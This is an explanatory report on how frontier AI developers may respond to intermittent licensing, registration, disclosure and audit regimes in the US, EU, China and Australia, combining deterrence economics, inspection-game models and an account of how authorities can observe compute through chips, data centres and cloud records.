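# How AI developers respond to intermittent licensing and audits

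## Licences, audits and four ways a regime can be intermittent

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 2023 and 2026, governments in the United States, Europe and China began to require these companies to publish safety plans, report accidents, file their details with an agency and, in Illinois, pay an outside auditor to check on them. Few of these duties apply equally at all times and in all places. An auditor comes once a year, a legislature postpones a starting date, a new president revokes an order, or a law in one state has no equivalent in the next. An *intermittent regime* is a set of rules whose inspections, legal force or enforcement come and go over time or differ between places.

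A developer under such a regime can comply in full, comply only on paper, behave differently around inspections, stay outside the rules' scope, withhold information, leave the market or carry on without registering. So far, it is hard to observe which of these options developers choose. California's SB 53, the oldest American state law on frontier models, has been in force only since January 2026, according to the trade news site The Paypers.

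### Permission, notice, disclosure and audit

*Licensing* means that a firm must get permission before it develops, releases or operates something. The firm has to wait for an answer, and the authority can refuse. Nuclear power plants operate on these terms, but none of the American or European rules on frontier models requires such permission.

*Registration* is a duty to tell an authority that one exists or operates, whether or not the authority approves. It can be worded much like a licence. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only the firm's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, not the safety of its models, and the section gives the state office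 no ground for refusing a filing. A developer that fails to file risks having to pay, after a hearing, $1,000 a day (about $365,000 a year) plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. Illinois has nearly the same clause, but requires renewal every year instead of every two.

A *disclosure duty* requires a firm to publish or hand over information at set moments. California, New York and Illinois require almost the same disclosures. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which covers ten topics, including how the firm decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in that case and how it secures the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must send the state a summary of any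 assessment of catastrophic risk from the use of its models inside the company. It must also report critical safety incidents. The statutes' threshold for a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds. The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish the framework, failing to follow it, or making a materially false statement about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to verify their claims.

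An *audit* is an examination of a firm or model against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible for it. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted ones, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe material deviations and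 assess internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

Fortune (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a review of whether developers comply with their own policies, and the statute largely supports that description. The auditor tests compliance with a section that mainly requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could probably pass.

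California took a different route. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, anyone selling covered AI audits in California must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors may also seek a voluntary state credential as an "independent verification organization". Developers don't have to buy an audit, but they have some reason to want one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the developer's use of an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

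New York City's Local Law 144 also requires audits, but it places the duty on employers and employment agencies, not on AI developers as such. An employer or agency may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Evidence about compliance with the law is therefore evidence about users of AI.

China's filing rules are the closest to a licence. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider of a public-facing service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the regulator examines the model before its public launch, so filing works much like applying for permission, even though the term suggests only notifying the authorities.

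### Compute and revenue thresholds

The three state laws apply above a *compute threshold* of 10^26 operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that formula, a model with one trillion active parameters reaches 10^26 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about a month to perform that many operations.

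The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer makes later, so a model can cross the threshold well after its first training run. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but it appeals to legislators because a firm can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

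Under a second threshold, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller firm with a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a basic release report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil-penalty clauses in all three statutes cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller firm cannot be fined under those clauses for breaching these duties.

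Both thresholds may change. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a firm can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### The rules as they stood in December 2026

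| Regime | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of such models; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Duties since 2 Aug 2025; fines possible since 2 Aug 2026 | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since Jan 2026 | $1m per violation |
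| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration (AB 1405); voluntary credential (SB 813) | Registry due in 2027; registration compulsory from 1 Jan 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 Jan 2027 | $1m, then $3m per later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |
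| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit from 1 Jan 2028 | As New York |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | Enforcement since July 2023 | $500, then up to $1,500 per later violation |
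| China's filing rules | Providers of public generative AI services that could shape opinion | Security assessment and filing | In force since Aug 2023 | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Signed 29 Sept 2026 | None (voluntary) |
| Australian proposal | Frontier AI companies that seek to operate in Australia | Six safety and security duties | Announced 10 Nov 2026; no date for a bill | No amount announced |

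The European maximum penalty comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which applies only to general-purpose models. California's SB 53, as enacted, sets a maximum of $1 million. Amendments had lowered it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York has already opened a registration portal to prepare for its starting date, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, the National Law Review reports. In Illinois, the Act applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit. It sets no later date for release reports and incident reports, so these appear to start with the Act in January 2027, a year before the framework on which the fuller release reports depend.

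Australia's plan is the least settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists six duties: security controls, responsibility for serious model risks, access for independent evaluators, quick incident reports, published frameworks and compliance with updated standards. The government also proposed a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The plan may or may not become a licence, depending on drafting that the government has yet to release. "Seeking to operate" could mean that the duties are a condition of entry, or it could just describe which firms are covered.

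### Four kinds of intermittency

One law can be intermittent in several ways at once. Illinois requires a yearly audit, starting in January 2028, a year after its Act takes effect. The Act applies in only one state out of fifty, and the Attorney General decides when to sue.

The yearly audit leaves *gaps between inspections*. A developer that releases a model the week after its auditor finishes can operate that model for most of a year before the next outside check. In the meantime, the state receives release reports, quarterly summaries and incident reports, but the developer writes all of them. The main independent channel is the staff, and Illinois protects employees responsible for critical safety risks when they report dangers or violations to the state. Placing verification organisations on site at frontier companies could close these gaps. According to Mondaq, Governor Newsom's executive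 order of 18 September 2026 called for recommendations on doing so by mid-November.

*Rules that start, stop or slip* change the duty itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department on training models with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The first reports were due in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the duty lasted about a year.

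The European Union postponed its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, six days before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these requirements to 2 December 2027. It also moved the requirements for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to 2 August 2028. The delay left companies that had finished preparing in the same legal position as those that had never started.

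The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. An early launch can therefore keep a system outside the rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The high-risk duties affect frontier developers mainly when their models are used in such systems. Providers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission had no power to fine them.

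The American state laws could stop too. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, LegiScan's record shows, so the likelier threat comes from the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center discusses the Trahan-Obernolte draft bill in Congress, which would turn the three states' template into one federal framework and preempt other state law.

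Until that happens there are *differences between places*. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York or Illinois. Only Illinois requires an auditor, and most states have no comparable law. How much room these differences leave developers is disputable, because the RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. Davis Wright Tremaine already calls the common template a de facto national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with European privacy law. This is still a forecast, since two of the three laws have yet to take effect.

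With *bursts of enforcement*, the rule stays the same but the authority's effort to enforce it changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs national campaigns against a chosen abuse for a few months at a time. In April 2025 it announced a three-month campaign on the misuse of AI. One target was generative services that had reached the public without completing a filing that had been required for more than a year and a half.

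## When compliance pays: detection, penalties and the chance of repeal

A company can compare what it would save by breaking an expensive rule with what it would lose if caught. Economists usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

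### The deterrence condition

Take a firm that cares only about money and neither likes nor dislikes risk. It complies when

g ≤ p × d × F

where g is the gain from violating (mostly the compliance cost that the firm saves), p is the chance of an inspection, d is the chance that an inspection finds the violation, and F is the penalty. Becker used a single probability, the chance of conviction. Splitting it in two separates an authority that rarely looks from one that looks but cannot recognise what it sees. The product p × d is the *detection probability*. The formula also assumes that the authority punishes every violation it finds. If it lets half of them go, the right-hand side halves.

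Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping risk assessments that its published framework promises. Even if California were certain to find out and imposed its maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would end up $4 million ahead, unless the state could treat the conduct as five or more separate violations. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover comes to $1.2 billion for a firm with a turnover of $40 billion, so a detection probability of about 0.4% (5 divided by 1,200) is enough to deter that firm. But regulators may impose far less than the maximum. If the firm expects a fine of $50 million, the detection probability has to be 10% to deter it.

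*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for India's data protection law, using illustrative figures. A firm saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying and risks a fine of 2.5 billion, so a 4% chance of detection and punishment would deter it even if it had nothing else to lose. The book concludes that an under-resourced enforcement board would produce non-compliance even under a well-drafted statute. The same seems true of the EU's fines. In the California example, the fine is too small for better detection to solve the problem.

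Becker also concluded that if offenders are neutral about risk, the state can halve the probability of conviction, double the punishment and get the same deterrence with fewer police and judges. But many judges believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker showed that this belief, if true, implies that offenders like risk. Fines also have a practical limit, since a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds may care little whether a fine is $100 million or $1 billion.

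Evidence from outside AI supports the basic prediction. *Certainty of Punishment* cites reviews of research on crime and regulation in which likelier or larger penalties reduced offences. But a firm can also respond to tougher enforcement by spending money to hide violations, which lowers d. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* notes that economists have given much attention to how such efforts weaken enforcement. A firm may also be able to leave the regime, an option that *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) adds to the standard model. When firms can hide violations or leave, a higher fine may not increase compliance.

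### Why a higher fine can mean fewer inspections

In the condition above, the chance of inspection is fixed, but in practice an agency decides where to send its staff based partly on how many violations it expects to find. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point with the *inspection game*. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the game in its simplest form in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

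A firm chooses whether to comply or violate, and at the same time an inspector chooses whether to inspect. An inspection always finds a violation if there is one, so d = 1. Violating earns the firm g, and the firm also pays a fine F if it is inspected. Inspecting costs the inspector c, and catching a violator is worth b. We assume that the fine exceeds the gain (F > g) and that a catch is worth more than an inspection costs (b > c).

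No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the firm always complied, the inspector would stop coming, and then the firm would do better by violating, which would bring the inspector back. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both choose at random with particular odds:

- Violating earns the firm g − pF on average and complying earns it nothing, so the firm is indifferent when the inspection rate is p* = g/F.
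- If the firm violates with probability q, an inspection earns the inspector qb − c on average and staying away earns nothing, so the inspector is indifferent when the violation rate is q* = c/b.

In equilibrium, the size of the fine affects how often the agency inspects but not how often the firm violates. With a gain of $5 million from violating and a fine of $1.2 billion, the agency inspects 0.42% of the time. If an inspection costs $200,000 and catching a violation is worth $2 million to the agency, the firm violates 10% of the time. If the fine doubles, the firm stops violating at first, because the old inspection rate is more than enough to deter it. The inspectors then find nothing and turn to other work, until they inspect only 0.21% of the time and violating is as attractive as before. The violation rate returns to 10%. To lower it, the government would have to make inspections cheaper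 or give inspectors more reason to catch violators. Halving the cost of an inspection, for example, would cut the violation rate to 5%.

The California example falls outside this game because the fine is smaller than the gain from violating. The developer saves $5 million and can be fined only $1 million, so it violates whatever the inspector does.

*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews a dispute over this result between Tsebelis and the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen. Tsebelis assumed that the inspector cannot commit to a policy. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied that police often announce a policy and stick to it even when they would gain by departing from it, and that penalties then do reduce crime. The Illinois audit looks like such a commitment. The statute fixes the schedule and the developer pays, so the auditor comes whether or not anyone expects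 to find a violation. The state attorneys general, who choose when to investigate, are closer to Tsebelis's inspector.

The result also depends on the inspector gaining nothing from the size of a fine. If an agency keeps the money or wins prestige from a record penalty, b rises with F and the violation rate c/b falls. The result further assumes that firms and inspectors face all-or-nothing choices. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that fines matter again when both can adjust their effort by degrees. Franckx studied an intermediate case, in which a firm picks from several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in the fines did not alter how often the firm chose each level, but large ones could change which levels it chose between.

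Franckx also describes a case in which an inspection costs the agency more than it would gain from catching even the worst violation. The agency then never inspects, and the firm spends nothing on compliance, however high the fine. This could happen with an agency that has no technical staff, because checking a frontier model would be very expensive for it.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, rather than calculating their best strategy, until everyone in a group behaves alike. Penalties usually eliminated violations when they were either high or close in size to the gain from violating. Violators were most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. The model is a doubtful guide to frontier AI, because the few companies involved have legal departments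 that can calculate whether to comply.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) adapts the game to machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained AI model. The auditor chooses how intensively to test, and more intensive testing raises the chance of detection and the auditor's costs. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and must also carry out the unlearning, which makes its model perform worse. For a frontier developer too, an order to change or withdraw a model could cost far more than the fine, so F should include that cost. *Governing AI Forgetting* assumes that the auditor already knows the relevant technical features of the model, for example from a registry under the EU AI Act. Without that knowledge, the auditor would find it harder to choose the right amount of testing.

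### Waiting for repeal

A firm also has to consider whether the rule will last. Suppose compliance requires a *sunk cost* of 10, money the firm cannot get back if the rule is repealed. After accounting for the chance of detection, a firm that violates the rule expects to pay 12 in penalties if the regime survives and nothing if it doesn't. Under a permanent regime the firm complies, since 10 is less than 12. If the regime has only a 70% chance of surviving, the expected penalty falls to 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, the same as if every fine were cut by 30%, and violating is cheaper. Compliance is cheaper only if the chance of survival exceeds 83% (10 divided by 12).

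The example leaves out that a firm can often wait to see whether the regime survives and then comply late. If lateness costs it 1 in penalties, its expected cost is 0.7 × (10 + 1) = 7.7, which is lower still. But a firm that starts late may have to pay more for rushed work, or may lose customers who wanted a compliant supplier. The example also ignores interest on the money and any influence the firms have on the legislature. If most of an industry is unprepared when a deadline approaches, a postponement becomes easier to argue for, and firms that expect this have one more reason to wait.

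Complying with a law may still benefit a developer after that law is repealed. If Congress replaced the three state laws with a federal version of their template, a developer that had built its procedures around the template could keep most of those procedures. The decision to comply therefore depends on the chance that the duty will survive somewhere the developer does business, which is higher than the chance that any one statute will survive.

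The risk of repeal probably also affects compliance with some duties more than others. Filing contact details costs little, and a firm can stop doing it the day the law ends. Protecting model weights against a well-equipped thief may require new buildings, hardware and staff. Developers who think the law may be repealed are therefore likely to file the paperwork on time and put off the expensive safeguards, even though the safeguards probably do more to reduce risk.

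### Targeting firms by their record

*Regulatory dealing* summarises a puzzle that economists faced by the 1980s: the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it observed, and expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation based on firms' compliance records.

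*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) restates his model. The agency sorts firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and low fines, and a strict group, with more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back. Compliance in the strict group therefore saves the firm a fine and may also return it to the lenient group.

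In one example, compliance costs 200 per period. Inspectors visit the lenient group with a probability of 20% and fine violators 50. They visit the strict group with a probability of 50% and fine violators 300. The expected fines are therefore 10 and 150, both less than the cost of complying, so nobody should comply under the simple deterrence condition. The table gives the total expected cost for a firm that starts in the strict group and values each period at 90% of the one before.

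| Strategy | If passing an inspection brings a 90% chance of release | If it brings a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply in the strict group, violate in the lenient one | 877 | 1,737 |
| Never comply | 1,500 | 1,500 |

If a firm in the strict group has a good chance of release, its cheapest strategy is to comply until the agency moves it back to the lenient group, then violate until it is caught again. If the chance is poor, the firm never complies. Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students. In the version with a 90% chance of release, participants complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient one. The model predicts 100% and 0%, so it correctly predicted which group would comply more but overestimated the difference.

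Evidence from American plants suggests that escalating enforcement greatly reduces pollution damage. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated a model of plants under the EPA's air pollution rules, which impose high fines and a special designation on repeat offenders. In the model, removing escalation would raise pollution damages by 164% if fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damages at their original level.

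But it isn't clear that regulators should concentrate on the worst offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2018) studied the US Clean Water Act and found that one more sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. A credible threat against a firm that rarely offends uses few enforcement resources, because the regulator seldom has to carry it out. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may fail when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

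The American AI laws use only part of this idea. New York and Illinois set higher maximum fines for later violations, but developers with clean records don't get fewer audits in Illinois. The threat of repeal weakens targeting too, because targeting relies on the firm expecting the regime to last. If the firm in the table, with a 90% chance of release, also sees a 50% chance in every period that the regime will end, complying until release costs it about 281 and never complying costs it about 273. It therefore never complies.

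### Random and periodic inspections

An agency with a limited budget must also choose between fixed dates and surprise visits. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses this choice for a firm whose income depends on its reputation. In the model, the firm's quality is either high or low and changes from time to time. High quality is more likely when the firm makes an effort, which outsiders cannot observe. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public, and the regulator commits in advance to an inspection policy that keeps the firm at full effort.

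When inspection dates are fixed, a firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, because the next one is far away and any improvement made now may be gone by then. To keep the firm working even then, the regulator must schedule inspections close together. If an inspection is equally likely on any day, the firm's incentive stays constant, and the regulator can achieve the same effort with fewer visits.

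Suppose a full unit of effort costs half the extra income that a perfect reputation brings, quality is open to change about once a year on average, and the firm discounts future income by 10% a year. Under their formulas, fixed inspections then have to take place at least every six and a half months, while random ones can be about nine months apart on average.

Fixed inspection dates work better than random ones when the regulator mainly wants information. Soon after an inspection, the regulator still knows roughly how good the firm is, so it would learn little from a surprise visit. As an example, Varas and colleagues cite the periodic aircraft checks that American aviation rules require, which they contrast with random hygiene inspections of restaurants. When incentives and information both matter, the best policy can be to leave firms alone for a period after each inspection, then check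 some on a scheduled date and inspect the rest at random times.

The state audits a frontier developer both to make it keep up its precautions between audits and to learn how dangerous its models are. The mixed policy may therefore suit the state better than the single yearly audit that Illinois requires. However, the model by Varas and colleagues concerns reputation rather than fines, and they expect that adding direct monetary incentives would favour predictable inspections.

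Two models give different results on whether inspections should be random, because they make different assumptions about the firm. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball et al., 2023) models a worker on a long project who loses the job if an inspection catches him shirking. Periodic inspections are best if his work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Safety work at an AI developer mostly delays breakdowns, which favours random inspections. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that wants a firm to report its own lapses. In this model, periodic inspections achieve the maximum possible compliance, and the regulator suspends them while the firm reports that it is out of compliance. The incident reports under the state AI laws are a form of self-reporting, so the case for random inspections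 is weaker if developers report honestly.

### Motives other than fines

Apart from the reputation model, the analysis so far assumes that a firm complies only to avoid penalties. Real firms also have other reasons to comply, and the same calculation can include several of them.

*Reputation* adds a loss L to the fine, so the condition becomes g ≤ p × d × (F + L). In the Indian example, a reputational loss of 1 billion rupees lowers the detection probability needed for deterrence from 4% to 2.9%. Reputation could make a larger difference in California. If the developer that saves $5 million faces a 10% chance of detection, deterring it takes a total expected loss of $50 million if it is caught. The fine is at most $1 million, but a scandal might cost the other $49 million, which is less than a tenth of a year's sales for any developer above the $500 million revenue line. Scholz, in *Cooperation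 Deterrence and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, adds that an accusation alone brings social sanctions and indirect costs, so a firm may suffer before any court has ruled. The firm suffers these reputational losses only if the public finds out.

*Customers* are a less dependable source of pressure. A business that buys access to a model will notice if the model is unreliable or leaks the business's data, and can switch to a competitor. But the state laws are mainly about catastrophes, and most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer. Customers may therefore pay for better performance and ignore a missing risk assessment.

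*Liability* gives developers a reason to comply even when no inspector comes, because people harmed by a model can sue. If skipping the assessments raises the chance of a $1 billion damages award by half a percentage point, the expected cost is $5 million, which cancels the saving. But plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a model caused their loss, and no firm can pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters. It can also discourage firms from documenting hazards honestly, since a written warning may later help a plaintiff.

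Staff who report violations to the state make detection between audits more likely. They can also resign, which would hurt a developer that depends on a few hundred specialists. But employees who own shares in the company, like its other owners, profit from an early release.

*Sincere concern about risk* lowers g itself. Managers who believe that their model could help someone kill thousands of people weigh that risk against the $5 million they would save by skipping a safety test, and they may run the test even if no law requires it. Scholz uses "cooperation" to mean compliance beyond what a purely self-interested firm would offer an agency focused on deterrence. But concern can also raise g when managers think their company is more careful than its rivals, because they may conclude that a rule that slows them down makes the world less safe.

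Sincere concern is difficult to tell from self-interest. Signing the voluntary White House Accord is weak evidence of concern, and giving up revenue to delay a risky model would be stronger. Cason and Gangadharan mention that a firm may also comply early to encourage regulators to set higher standards for the whole industry, which raises its rivals' costs but can look like public spirit. The revenue threshold in the state AI laws limits this strategy because smaller competitors escape most of the burden.

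*Building Better Compliance* finds a little truth in many regulators' belief that most firms will obey willingly as long as the government punishes the few that refuse. But it warns that the proportions vary between industries and over time, and that unwillingness to comply may become the norm in an industry under economic stress. A frontier developer that is falling behind its competitors, or running short of money for its next training run, is under that kind of stress. Its managers may be as worried about AI as they were a year earlier and still decide that they can no longer afford to comply.

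## What authorities can see of computing power

An authority can punish only the violations it finds, and most of a frontier developer's work is invisible from outside the company. Computing power is the main exception. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which somebody has to make, sell, house, power and cool. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. Compute is detectable because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and quantifiable because people can count chips and operations. A handful of companies also control the supply. Data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree, because anyone who obtains them can copy them almost for free.

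### From the chip factory to the training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Each company has its own order and production records. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so no single government can simply demand all these records. The United States gets around this partly through export law, which also covers foreign products that rely on American technology. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a US rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires chip factories and packaging firms anywhere in the world to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US has neither approved nor authorised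 the designer.

Authorities can also look at sales records. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so the research organisation Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue, according to the *Methodology* for its chip sales data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. American officials can see more than this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, expects exporters to check their customers and keep records for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. But these records cover only exports,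 so a sale from an American chip designer to an American data centre doesn't produce any.

The building is the hardest part to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Local governments hold the permits and often publish them. Diesel generators, for example, need an air-quality permit, and the application may show the number of buildings, the address and the owner. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the method can also produce large errors, as when Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had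 mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

The largest AI data centres can now draw as much power as a power station produces. Epoch AI covers 96 data centres whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total. The largest by power is Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the site could perform 10^26 operations, the American compute threshold, in about two and a half days. Epoch estimates that such sites cost $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so lenders, builders, utilities and planning offices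 know about them before they open.

Even so, Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large sites, most of them in the United States, and many data centres under 100 MW never make the news. Some large sites are also difficult to measure. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

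Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centers only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed the few smaller ones in its sample, so intelligence agencies may do better. At the speed assumed above, a site with 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations but only a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, so satellite images are much more useful for enforcing the American one.

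Power bills could confirm what the images suggest, but authorities would need the utility's cooperation to get them. A steady 10 MW load also doesn't prove that a site is running AI, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

Many developers rent their chips, so *cloud accounts* are another source of information. The provider knows who rented how many chips and for how long, because it has to bill them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster in one data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. They also had to report any foreign customer who rented enough compute for a very large training run.

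The November 2026 rule partly restores scrutiny of cloud customers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (about 760 H100s) remotely to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A chip supplier has to find out who its customer's customers are to know whether it needs a licence. But a safety regulator learns nothing from the rule about a Californian developer that rents chips in Texas.

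The training run leaves the fewest traces outside the company. The developer has the logs that show how many operations the run performed. In the European Union, Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. From 2028, auditors in Illinois should be able to ask for the logs.

### What the traces leave out

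From outside, an authority can estimate how many chips a site has, how much power they use and often who owns them, but it can't see what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates the site's power and computing capacity but labels the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". When a developer rents from a cloud company, the two companies often keep secret how much of a site the developer uses.

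The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, the use of finished models. The number of chips and the time they ran therefore give only an upper limit on the size of any training run. In California's yearly review of its definitions, public evidence about hardware can show that a firm probably had too few chips to reach 10^26 operations, but it can't show that a firm with enough chips reached that number.

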